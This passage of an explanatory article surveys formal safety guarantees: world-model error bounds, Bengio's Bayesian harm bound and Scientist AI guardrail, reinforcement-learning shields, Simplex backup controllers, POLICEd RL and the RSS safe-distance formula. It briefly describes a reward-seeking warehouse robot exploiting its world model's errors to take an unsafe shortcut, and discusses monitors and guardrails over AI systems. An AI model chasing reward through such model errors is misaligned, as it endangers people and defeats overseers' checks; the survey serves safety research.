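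None of these options yields a specification for "never give harmful advice". Ammann concedes that natural language is too open for anyone to formally specify safety for chatbots in general. The framework fits areas that scientists understand well and that are not dominated by chaotic processes, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

Critics consider this concession damaging. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted and turned down an offer of co-authorship, complained that advocates discuss feasibility in closed, well-understood areas but argue that guarantees are necessary for near-future AI in general. Another commenter asked how anyone would specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology, one of the dangers Ammann names.

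The framework's supporters would deal with that danger by keeping people away from the most capable systems. These systems would work on agreed, narrow tasks, and people would receive only the results. One suggestion is robots that install solar panels without harming animals and speak to people only from a tightly structured script. This approach is consistent, and such tasks could be very valuable, but it means giving up, at least above some level of capability, the general assistants that more than a billion people now use. A guarantee for the solar robots would also not protect anyone from a competitor's chatbot.

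### When the world model is wrong

A footnote in the framework paper shows how errors in the world model limit the value of a proof. Suppose that at each step, a model that has been right so far goes wrong with probability at most ε. It then stays right for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, and a proof covering those steps supports about that much confidence in the system's safety. For n = 1,000, this bound is about 37% if ε = 0.001 and 99.9% if ε = 0.000001. A system can remain safe while its model is wrong, so the chance of an accident may be lower than the chance of a model error, but the proof gives no reason to expect safety once the model is wrong.

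The confidence also declines with time. A controller that makes one decision a second completes 1,000 steps in 17 minutes. With ε = 0.000001, confidence falls from 99.9% at that point to about 92% after a day and 7% after 30 days. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests verifying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass again or switch to a safe mode. Engineers can correct the model at each renewal, but if they learn nothing new, many short guarantees carry the same total risk as one long one.

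Engineers must also establish the value of ε. If they rely on observation alone, the rule of three applies again, and showing with 95% confidence that ε is below one in a million takes about 3 million steps without a discrepancy. They can do better when they have independent reasons to trust the model, such as the well-tested physics of an electric heater, but they mostly lack such reasons for a model of a clinic's patients.

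Ammann replies that a model can give bounds instead of exact predictions. For example, it can specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, just as the heater's model specifies only that the water warms by at most 3u degrees a minute. Such bounds are far less likely to be wrong than precise predictions, so they reduce ε, but they also rule out more safe actions.

Ammann also mentions Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot. Its developers trained it in a simulation that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but it had no proved limit on its error, and a guarantee would need one.

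The formula treats ε as a fixed limit, but an AI system that optimises can make that limit hard to justify. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, imagines a warehouse robot that has learned mostly in the main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that appears to offer a higher reward, and its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data contain no forklifts there. A model's mistakes are often largest where data are scarce, and a system that seeks reward will go to those places if the mistakes make them look attractive.

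Delgrange proposes that the robot should keep estimating how reliable its model is in each area and treat the shortcut as uncertified until it has more data. This is still a research agenda. According to Delgrange, existing methods for verifying a system while it learns need an accurate model of the parts of the environment that affect safety, need fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large problems.

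Ammann's more general defence is that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that guaranteed safe AI at least makes them explicit. The first claim is true, since testing relies on future conditions resembling the tests, and training a model to behave well relies on the good behaviour carrying over to new situations. Stating an assumption also has practical value. The owner of the heater can measure whether the tank warms by at most 3 degrees a minute, and a monitor can cut the power if it warms faster.

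The defence is weaker as an argument that the framework's assumptions are no harder to justify than those of other approaches. Reporting that a system passed 10,000 tests is a modest claim, but a developer who reports a risk below one in a million needs a world model that is correct to the same degree. Writing down the model's assumptions does not make them that reliable.

A guarantee that depends on conditions is more useful when something checks those conditions, so Hatfield-Dodds went too far in arguing that monitoring for errors in the model would be "entirely pointless" if people believed in the guarantee. But the monitor has to detect a deviation from the model while a safe alternative still exists. It could do so for a tank that warms slightly too fast, but probably not for a new virus.

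Since the assumptions can fail, it makes sense to combine methods that would fail for different reasons. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which an international group of researchers drew up in 2025, follows this principle of defence in depth. It divides research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Formal guarantees belong mainly to the first area, as one layer of protection among several. The framework's advocates take a similar view, and Ammann and Goldhaber presented it as part of a wider portfolio.

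### Bengio's bound over many theories

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the framework, has pursued a version that doesn't require choosing a single world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of theories of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of an action's risk could understate a danger that the correct theory predicts. Using the highest estimate is safe, but a single absurd theory could then block every action.

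Their solution weighs caution against plausibility. Each theory has a prior probability, which the observed data then raise or lower by Bayes' rule to give a posterior probability. For a proposed action, the method multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm that it predicts, and selects the theory with the largest product. That theory's estimate of harm becomes the limit. Here is an example with three theories:

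| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.006 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0.090 |
| C | 10% | 50% | 0.050 |

The average risk is 14.6%, but the method reports a limit of 30% because B has the largest product of posterior and harm estimate. B's product is therefore at least as large as the true theory's. If the true theory has the highest posterior, B's posterior is no larger than the true theory's, so B's harm estimate must be at least as large as the true theory's. In the example, the limit holds if A is true, since the real risk is then 1%, but fails if C is true, since the real risk is then 50% and the data have not yet given C the highest posterior.

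Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the true theory will have the highest posterior and keep it. The proof assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior above zero, that no two candidates are identical, and that the observations are independent samples from one unchanging source. They do not show how many observations are enough, and a user cannot tell from the posteriors whether that number has been reached.

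An AI system that acts in the world usually violates the independence condition, since what it sees depends on what it did before. A weaker result still applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, so the worst harm predicted by any theory above that threshold is a valid limit with the same probability. If the true theory has a prior of at least one in 1,000 and δ is 1%, the threshold is one in 100,000. All three theories in the example pass it, so the limit rises to 50%. Greater confidence requires a lower threshold, which lets in more far-fetched theories and makes the limit less useful.

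The most demanding condition is that the true theory must be among the candidates. If it is not, the posterior concentrates on the theories that predict the data best overall, which may predict everyday events very well but be wrong about a rare disaster. In practice, posteriors over a rich set of theories can also only be approximated, and the proofs do not cover approximation errors.

The method changes the specification problem more than it solves it. Developers do not have to write a formula for harm, and if an instruction is ambiguous, different theories can represent its different meanings, so the system does not have to use a single interpretation that may be wrong. However, some process must supply data about harm, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues left its design to future work. For the clinic, people would again have to judge which advice had hurt someone. The researchers also describe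 how a system could reach a state in which harm occurs but is not recorded, which is another way a stand-in measure can fail.

In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, and proposed a design called Scientist AI. Its core is the Predictor, a network with no goals of its own that is trained to estimate the probability that a statement is true. A separate program can use the Predictor as a guardrail by having it estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm.

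*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest argument for its safety. Before training, a program rewrites most source texts as records of what someone claimed. The sentence "this drug is safe" becomes the fact that a certain company said so on a certain date, and the Predictor separately estimates whether the drug is safe. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of people using its predictions, so it has no direct incentive to steer events. In use, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it gives no answer, and withholds the answer if the logarithm of their ratio exceeds a set threshold. If the risk of harm is 1% without the answer and 2% with it, the odds roughly double and the logarithm is about 0.7.

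The main theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that training will produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even behind the guardrail. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If this took 20 particular errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance in a randomly initialised network, all 20 would occur together with probability 10⁻²⁰. Training could accidentally make the combination more likely, but Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that the increase would be far too small to make a dangerous Predictor likely.

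The main uncertainty is whether the errors are that independent. A single general tendency, such as underrating a whole class of harms, could produce all of them. The theorem therefore assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare among those that fit the training objective about equally well. The paper gives arguments for this assumption, but finding out whether it is true would require a working system. The rewriting program, on which much of the argument depends, exists only as a list of requirements.

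The 2026 guarantee also covers less than the 2024 bound, which was meant to limit the probability of harm under the true theory. The new theorem measures harm by the ideal posterior, the best estimate that can be derived from the available data and prior. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, a perfectly trained Predictor will miss it without violating the guarantee. The guarantee does not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, or deliberate misuse.

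Developers can at least test whether a Predictor's probabilities are consistent. Suppose it gives a 20% chance of a storm, a 50% chance of a flood if the storm comes and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The chance of a flood must then be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%, so if the Predictor gives 30% when asked directly, at least one of its figures is wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) applies this kind of test to leading language models, in cases where they must infer a hidden factor from evidence, and notes that earlier studies had found language models breaking even simpler rules of probability. A reliable guardrail would have to pass such tests, but passing wouldn't be enough to show it was reliable, because a consistent Predictor can still underestimate the chance of every flood.

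## Shields: letting a learning agent choose only among safe actions

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A learned system, called an agent, observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. A training program then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. To find good actions, the agent has to try unfamiliar ones, and some of these may cause accidents. Designers can subtract reward for each accident, but the agent still has to have accidents to learn from the penalty, and it may never stop having them.

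Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) to work out the permitted set in advance and keep the agent inside it from the first trial. Their shield does the same job as the small program that guards the water heater, whose rule, T + 3u ≤ 60, was simple enough to find by hand. For harder cases, the designers supply a specification and a model of the surroundings, and an algorithm finds the rule.

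### Finding the safe set

Like the heater at 59 degrees with a hot element, a car speeding towards a cliff can still meet the specification when no action will save it. To find such states in advance, the algorithm treats safety as a game in which the agent picks an action and the surroundings respond in any way that the model allows:

1. Start with all states that meet the specification.
2. Delete every state in which no action is certain to lead to one of the remaining states, whatever the surroundings do.
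3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

The states that remain form the safe set. In each safe state, the permitted actions are those that keep the agent in the safe set however its surroundings respond. Every safe state has at least one such action, because step 2 would otherwise have deleted it. An agent that starts in the safe set and takes only permitted actions therefore always has a permitted action available and never violates the specification. The algorithm always finishes if there are finitely many states, because every pass except the last deletes at least one.

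In a smaller version of an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a water tank must always hold between 1 and 19 litres. Every three steps, the agent sets a valve to open or closed. An open valve adds 2 litres a step, and users draw 0 or 1 litre a step. Over three steps, the level therefore rises by 3 to 6 litres with the valve open and falls by 0 to 3 litres with it closed.

Opening the valve is safe up to 13 litres, because 13 + 6 = 19. Closing it is safe from 4 litres, because 4 − 3 = 1. All 19 levels have at least one safe action, so the algorithm deletes nothing. The shield forces the valve open below 4 litres and closed above 13, and from 4 to 13 the agent chooses freely. The agent can use this freedom to pursue goals that nobody has specified formally. In the original example, the designers do not know how the energy needed to keep the water hot depends on the level, and the agent learns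 to save energy.

If the upper limit is 9 litres, opening is safe only at 3 litres or below, and closing is safe only at 4 litres or above. Every level then has exactly one safe action. The guarantee is as strong as before, but the shield now determines every action and leaves the agent no choice.

Now suppose that the limit is still 9 litres, but an open valve may add either 2 or 3 litres in any step. Opening could add 9 litres before the next decision, which would overflow the tank from any level. Only closing remains, and the algorithm deletes everything in three passes:

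| Pass | Levels left at the start | Levels deleted | Why closing is not safe there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | The tank may fall below 1 litre |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 4 to 6 | The level may fall to between 1 and 3, already deleted |
| 3 | 7 to 9 | 7 to 9 | The level may fall to between 4 and 6, already deleted |

An empty safe set means no controller, learned or not, can guarantee the specification in this model. The real tank might still run for years without trouble if the inflow rarely reached 3 litres. The designers could measure the inflow more precisely, relax the limits or buy a bigger tank. With the 19-litre limit, the same uncertainty would only lower the highest safe level for opening from 13 litres to 10.

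Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as the model permits. A shield forbids an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the agent could not reliably prevent a violation after taking it. Any unnecessary caution therefore comes from the model. A model that leaves out something the environment can do can make the shield too permissive. If the tank does something the model rules out, the construction counts the game as won, and the shield permits every action from then on.

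### The original experiments

A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or afterwards, by replacing any action that isn't permitted. The second arrangement also works with an agent that has finished training. If the shield replaces an action during training, the designers must decide which of the two actions gets the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues tried punishing the rejected action and also tried giving it the reward that its replacement earned. With either method, the trained agent may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place. Alshiekh and colleagues also let some agents rank three actions, and the shield took the first permitted one.

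They tested the method on simulated tasks, using an ordinary desktop computer:

| Task | Specification | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | No crashes, and at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | Only unshielded agents had episodes with negative reward |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Only one shielded version found the best route |
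| Car driving round a block | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds | The shielded car never crashed, and the unshielded one still crashed at the end of training |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not needlessly without rescued divers | Not given | Same score as without a shield, and no violations |
| Water tank of 100 litres | Never dry or overflowing, and at least three steps between valve changes | Under 1 second | All agents found the best strategy, the shielded ones much sooner |

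Shielded agents often learned faster because they spent no time on disastrous actions. On the larger grid, the successful agent submitted three ranked actions and received no punishment for rejected ones. Agents that submitted a single action, or that were punished for rejected ones, learned a worse route. On the smaller grid, an unshielded agent trained with heavy penalties earned less reward than agents trained with the other methods.

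The shields were small because they left out almost everything about the task. The car's shield received only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, while the agent was a neural network that steered by position and heading. The tank's game had 602 states because it also had to record how recently the valve had moved.

These experiments show that shielding and learning can work together, but they hardly test the assumptions that would matter outside a computer. The designers gave the algorithm an exact model of the grids. For Seaquest, they read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the game's simulator, while the agent had to learn from the picture on the screen.

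### Larger worlds

The deletion algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the model, which grows exponentially with the number of things it describes. One tank with 19 levels has 19 states, seven connected tanks have about 900 million, and ten have about 6 trillion. According to Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best methods can handle billions of states, and real applications may need far more. Designers can shrink a model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as a delivery drone's destination.

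Designers can also divide the problem. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, split a model into connected parts and computed the parts of the shield in parallel. Their agents could observe only some of the state, which makes the computation harder. The method was faster and preserved the shield's properties, but it requires a problem that designers can split into parts.

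Another way to save time is to look only a few steps ahead while the agent runs. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues did this in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021). They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and found that the best available agents violated most of them. Their shield made the agents safer, but a limited search can approve an action that leads to a violation later. In the tank with the uncertain inflow, closing the valve at 9 litres looks safe for three or even six steps, although the tank may run too low within nine. Könighofer and colleagues point out in their 2022 survey that one method of computing shields during operation has no upper limit on its computing time, so it suits only agents that can safely wait for an answer.

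Most machines move through continuous positions and speeds, which no algorithm can list. The survey notes that finding the least restrictive shield is undecidable in general for such systems, so designers accept simpler rules that forbid more. Some of these rules are short formulas, like the one for the heater or the safe-distance rules for self-driving cars. *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (Bagci, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula to keep a robot within strict limits on contact force and speed. At each step, the program calculates the set of permitted actions from the current state of the robot's low-level controller, then projects the proposed action onto that set, which roughly means replacing it with the nearest permitted action. The program needs neither a list of states nor a search during operation. It covers only limits that engineers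 can express through the controller's state, a much narrower task than preventing every kind of accident.

Shields are still far from routine use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this mainly to a lack of software connecting the algorithms that compute shields with standard reinforcement learning tools. It provides a Python library to connect them and a set of small grid worlds for practice. Better software will help people who already have a model, but others will still have to build one.

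### When zero risk is too much to ask

The deletion algorithm treats unlikely events the same as likely ones. If the model includes the possibility of a sensor failure, the shield must allow for one at every step, which may leave no permitted actions. A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if the agent could afterwards keep the chance of an accident below a chosen limit, usually over a fixed number of steps.

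Könighofer and colleagues measured the trade-off by simulating a drone that delivers a package past buildings. The drone moved on a grid, and in each cell the wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course. The researchers trained agents without a shield and with shields that allowed a risk of 0%, 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route. The shields that allowed some risk let it fly between the buildings but slightly farther from them, and these agents learned fastest and earned the highest reward. The zero-risk shield made the drone fly all the way around the buildings, which lowered its final reward.

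A shield does not always reduce performance. In another simulation, the drone had to avoid a second drone, which the model assumed would try to collide with it. The shielded agent never collided and learned in a fraction of the time, while the unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward after many violations. The zero-risk rule had reduced performance near the buildings because it ruled out the best route, but here the drone already had to avoid the second drone to make a good delivery. Könighofer and colleagues also mention a subtler drawback of shielding, which is that it keeps an agent from experiencing unsafe states that can help it understand its task.

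A probabilistic shield applies its risk limit afresh at each decision, so the total risk of a mission can exceed the limit. A quantitative safety guarantee would need to bound that total. Suppose a drone must pass four gaps, and the limit for the whole flight is a 10% risk of crashing. At each gap it can fly fast, with a 10% risk of crashing, or slowly, with no risk. At the first gap the shield permits flying fast, because the drone could still meet the limit by flying slowly afterwards. The shield repeats this reasoning at each later gap without counting the risk already taken, so a drone that always flies fast crashes with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Könighofer and colleagues describe this problem with a similar example. A shield that tracked past risks would avoid it, but such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

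The probabilities usually have to come from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents whose designers know which outcomes each action can have but not how likely they are. The agent's experience provides estimates, and a program recomputes the shield as the estimates improve. The shield may start out conservative and allow more actions later.

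If the limit on the failure rate is 5% and a manoeuvre has succeeded in all 50 attempts so far, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 6%. A cautious shield would therefore forbid the manoeuvre until 60 attempts had succeeded, but the agent cannot make those attempts while the shield forbids them. Someone has to allow some risk during learning or get the data elsewhere, such as from a simulator.

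*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the training method so that the agent keeps to its constraints with high probability throughout learning, without needing a shield. The researchers trained agents for humanoid and flying robots in simulation and then ran them on real robots without further training. The method's guarantees about the simulated robot apply to the real one only as far as the simulator is accurate.

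### Switching to a backup controller

Engineers have long used Ammann's arrangement of an advanced controller and a more cautious backup, which they call the Simplex architecture. A decision module monitors the machine and hands control to the backup whenever the advanced controller might soon cause a violation. Engineers have to prove in advance that the backup is safe and that the module will always switch while the backup can still recover. There are standard methods for machines that follow linear equations, but no direct method for the many that do not.

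Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for a proved backup. Their system always keeps a complete plan that it has checked and that stays safe for ever, such as pulling over to the side of the road and stopping. At each step it does the following:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands to make a complete plan.
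3. The decision module works out what the plan would do. If the plan is safe for ever, it replaces the stored one.
4. The machine carries out the next command of the stored plan.

If the new plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the old plan stays in place, and its remaining steps are still safe. The stored plan is therefore safe at every step, provided the first one was. Both controllers can be black boxes and can make mistakes, because the proof concerns only the decision module.

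Mehmood and colleagues tested this with simulated F-16 fighter aircraft, which started evenly spaced on a large circle. The advanced controller sent each aircraft straight to the other side, so they would all have met in the middle. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system. The system's developers had analysed it mainly for pairs of aircraft, and proofs about such networks on their own do not rule out collisions. Aviation rules count less than 500 feet of horizontal separation as a near collision, and the decision module required 1,500 feet.

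| Number of aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them safe but sent them on large detours, while Black-Box Simplex changed the direct routes much less. With 15 aircraft, their paths resembled a roundabout, although nobody had programmed one.

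The results are impressive for a system with 240 variables, but they do not test the model, because the same simulator checked the plans and stood in for the real aircraft. The simulation also left out wind and sensor errors. To allow for such uncertainty, the module has to calculate every state the machine might reach. This took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with simple linear motion, but it is currently impractical for large nonlinear systems such as the aircraft. Even without these calculations, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft on a laptop, so one laptop simulating 15 aircraft in turn could look only about 7 seconds ahead in the 2 seconds between decisions.

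A system can also be safe without completing its task. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, by Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, reports simulations in which robots tried to swap places across a circle. With 13 or more robots, none reached its destination within 200 steps, although the safety theorem covers these runs as fully as the successful ones. The decision module kept sending all the robots outwards to avoid collisions, then letting them return. The researchers improved this by switching only as many robots as necessary to their backup plans. About 94% of the robots then arrived in runs with 13 robots, and about 59% in runs with 16.

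### Building the constraint into the agent

Shields and Simplex systems leave the agent as it is and control which commands reach the machine. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, instead constrain the agent's network to make a property of the trained agent itself provable. They consider a single limit, such as a maximum height for a robot's hand, and mark out a buffer just below it. Inside the buffer, they force the network to be affine, meaning each output is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each input. Outside the buffer, they leave the network unconstrained.

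At any point in a box, an affine function's value is a weighted average of its values at the corners. If the robot's motion were affine too, a hand that moved away from the limit at every corner of the buffer would do so everywhere else in the buffer, so checking the corners would be enough.

Real motion is only roughly affine, so the proof needs a safety margin. Suppose an affine formula predicts how fast the hand approaches the limit, with an error of at most ε anywhere in the buffer. Bouvier and colleagues require the hand to retreat at 2ε or faster at every corner. According to the formula, it then retreats at ε or faster at the corners, and therefore everywhere in the buffer. The true speed differs from the formula by at most ε, so the hand never gets closer to the limit while in the buffer. The buffer must also be wide enough that the hand cannot jump across it in one step.

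The method needs no equations for the robot. It needs only samples of how the robot moves, which developers can use to estimate ε. After training, the agent runs as an ordinary network without a guard. Bouvier and colleagues compared it with other methods on a simulated robotic arm with seven joints, which had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. Each trained agent made 500 attempts:

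| Method | Attempts that reached the target | Attempts without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| POLICEd RL | 93.4% | 100% |
| PPO-Barrier, which learns a safety rule from experience | 100% | 86.2% |
| CPO, which discourages violations during training | 2.0% | 89.9% |
| TD3, standard training with penalties for violations | 75.8% | 28.4% |
| POLICEd RL trained without penalties | 48.0% | 41.6% |

The last row shows that an affine buffer is not enough by itself. Training also has to make the network pass the check at the corners, which is not guaranteed. By the rule of three, 500 clean attempts alone would show only that violations occur in less than about 0.6% of attempts. The proof gives a stronger guarantee, but only if the estimate of ε is not too low. That estimate comes from samples, so the proof still relies on the kind of evidence it was supposed to improve on.

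The number of corners is another obstacle, because a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ of them. The arm's ten-dimensional state gives 1,024 corners, but 30 dimensions would give more than a billion. The theorem also requires that the motion involve no chance and that the agent's action directly change the speed at which the limited quantity grows. A motor that sets the hand's speed meets the second requirement when the limit is on height, but a motor that sets its acceleration does not, because the hand keeps moving for a while after the agent reacts. The heating element that stays hot causes the same difficulty. A follow-up, *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* by Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), extends the proof to such cases by using the buffer to slow the motion down, and demonstrates the method in simulations of a balancing pendulum and a space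 shuttle landing.

The methods in this section differ in what engineers check, and in what has to be true for the check to count:

| Method | What engineers or programs check | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | The safe set, usually before operation | The model includes everything the surroundings may do, and the system starts in the safe set |
| Simplex | The backup controller and the switching rule, before operation | The model of the machine is accurate |
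| Black-Box Simplex | Every new plan, during operation | The model is accurate, the decision module is correct and the first plan is safe |
| POLICEd RL | The corners of the buffer, after training | The motion is not random, ε is not too low and, in the original version, actions take effect directly |

POLICEd RL is the only one of the four that requires control over training, so it cannot help someone who has bought a finished agent. All four need correct information about the current state, which is the weakness Bloomfield and Rushby identified in guards. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

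## Self-driving cars: a formula for a safe distance

A self-driving car shares the road with people, so its model of the surroundings must include what they might do. If the model includes everything they could physically do, the safe set is empty. On a motorway with three or more lanes, for example, the cars around one in a middle lane could all steer towards it and make a crash unavoidable, a risk it could avoid only by staying off the road.

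Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, based a more modest specification on the legal duty of care. This duty requires drivers to allow for other people's reasonable mistakes, but not for everything that could happen. The three work at Mobileye, a supplier of self-driving technology, and call their specification Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

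1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on right of way. A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction.
4. Take care where something blocks the view.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

### How much room a car needs

For the first rule, RSS gives the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

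d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

- d is the gap from the rear car's front end to the front car's back end. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.
- v is the speed of the rear car, and w is the speed of the front car.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- b is the least that the rear car will brake afterwards.
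- B is the most that the front car will brake.

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the distance in which the front car can stop.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 1 second to respond, and may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second. It then covers 30 + 1 = 31 metres before braking and reaches 32 m/s, while the front car needs 56 metres to stop. The minimum gap depends on how hard the rear car can brake. The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

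| Rear car's braking, at least | Its braking distance | Safe gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 128 m | 103 m | 3.4 | 1,000 |
| 6 m/s² | 85 m | 60 m | 2.0 | 1,660 |
| 8 m/s² | 64 m | 39 m | 1.3 | 2,470 |

Assuming braking of 4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² reduces the road's capacity by about 40%. This may be the right assumption on a wet road, but on a dry one it makes cars leave larger gaps than they need.

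The braking figure for the front car is harder to choose, because the rear car's designer cannot know how good another car's brakes are. Suppose the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² and keeps the 60-metre gap, but the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. In the worst case that the rules allow, the rear car hits it at about 42 km/h. The designer could rule this out by assuming that the front car can stop instantly, but the gap would then grow to 116 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set these numbers. The formula can be used to work out what each choice implies, but people still have to decide how much risk to accept for how much traffic.

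### What the proof covers

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The rear car must then accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and afterwards brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

The proof works like the one for the water heater. While the gap is safe, the cars are not touching. If the gap stops being safe, it is exactly d at that moment, which leaves enough room for both cars to stop even if the front car brakes at B. The cars therefore cannot collide before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and from then on the same argument applies again.

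A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance. A situation counts as dangerous only when two cars are too close in both directions, because otherwise they cannot collide. If the cars were already in line and the gap between them has become too short, the rear car brakes. If they were already side by side and have drifted too close, they stop moving towards each other. In heavy traffic, the car works out a limit for each neighbour and follows the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that these limits never contradict each other. A small program can therefore apply them to the output of a learned driver, as a shield does.

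*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof of the rules for following another car. The researchers used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. They also translated the model into Python using a method that preserves the proof, and compared it with simulated driving. The proof does not cover sideways movement.

The main theorem of 2017 is that no collisions occur if all road users follow the rules. RSS also guarantees that a car that follows the rules is never responsible for a crash, but this is largely true by definition, since a road user is responsible only if it was involved in the crash and broke the rules. The substantial claim is that when all road users can see each other, at least one of those involved in any collision broke the rules.

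When something blocks a car's view, there can be a crash for which RSS holds neither of the vehicles involved responsible. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the leading car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The following car, which could not see the stationary vehicle, runs into it. The following car kept to the rules, which let it assume that the leading car was also keeping a safe distance. The leading car broke the rules but was not involved in the collision.

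### Not causing a crash and not hurting anyone

The guarantee is only that the car will not be at fault, so people can still be hurt. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it need not slow down. With the response time and acceleration used above and braking of 6 m/s², a car at 50 km/h needs about 36 metres to stop. If the pedestrian steps out closer than that and the car hits them, the car is not responsible. The car may also assume that no child will run out from behind a parked car, though many careful drivers would slow down if they saw a ball roll into the road.

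RSS is stricter in residential streets, where pedestrians have priority. A car must be able to stop at least 50 centimetres from someone who is standing still. This figure is based on the assumption that a person who starts moving will accelerate gently for half a second and then stop, which a running child may not do.

These gaps in protection are deliberate, because a car that had to allow for every possible movement of every pedestrian could hardly drive through a town. But a passenger or a parent who hears that a car is "provably safe" may expect more than a proof that the car will not be to blame for a crash.

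### The proof takes perception for granted

Every formula in RSS uses the true positions and speeds of other road users. A real car has to estimate them from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), usually with learned systems. If the car overlooks a cyclist, it can run the cyclist over even though its planning program follows every rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count such a crash as the car's fault, so even the narrow guarantee depends on trusting the car's perception.

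Their target is less than one such crash in a billion hours of driving. By their figures, people have a fatal crash about once in a million hours. Testing the whole perception system for a billion hours would require recordings from 3.3 million cars over a year. They instead propose building three separate systems that use different technology and letting the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous.

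Suppose each of three systems misses a danger with probability p per hour and reports a false one with the same probability. If any two systems make the same kind of mistake together at most c times as often as they would if their mistakes were independent, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most 6cp², because there are three pairs of systems and two kinds of mistake. If the mistakes are independent, c is 1, and each system may make each kind of mistake about once in 77,000 hours. Developers can test that with hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings instead of billions.

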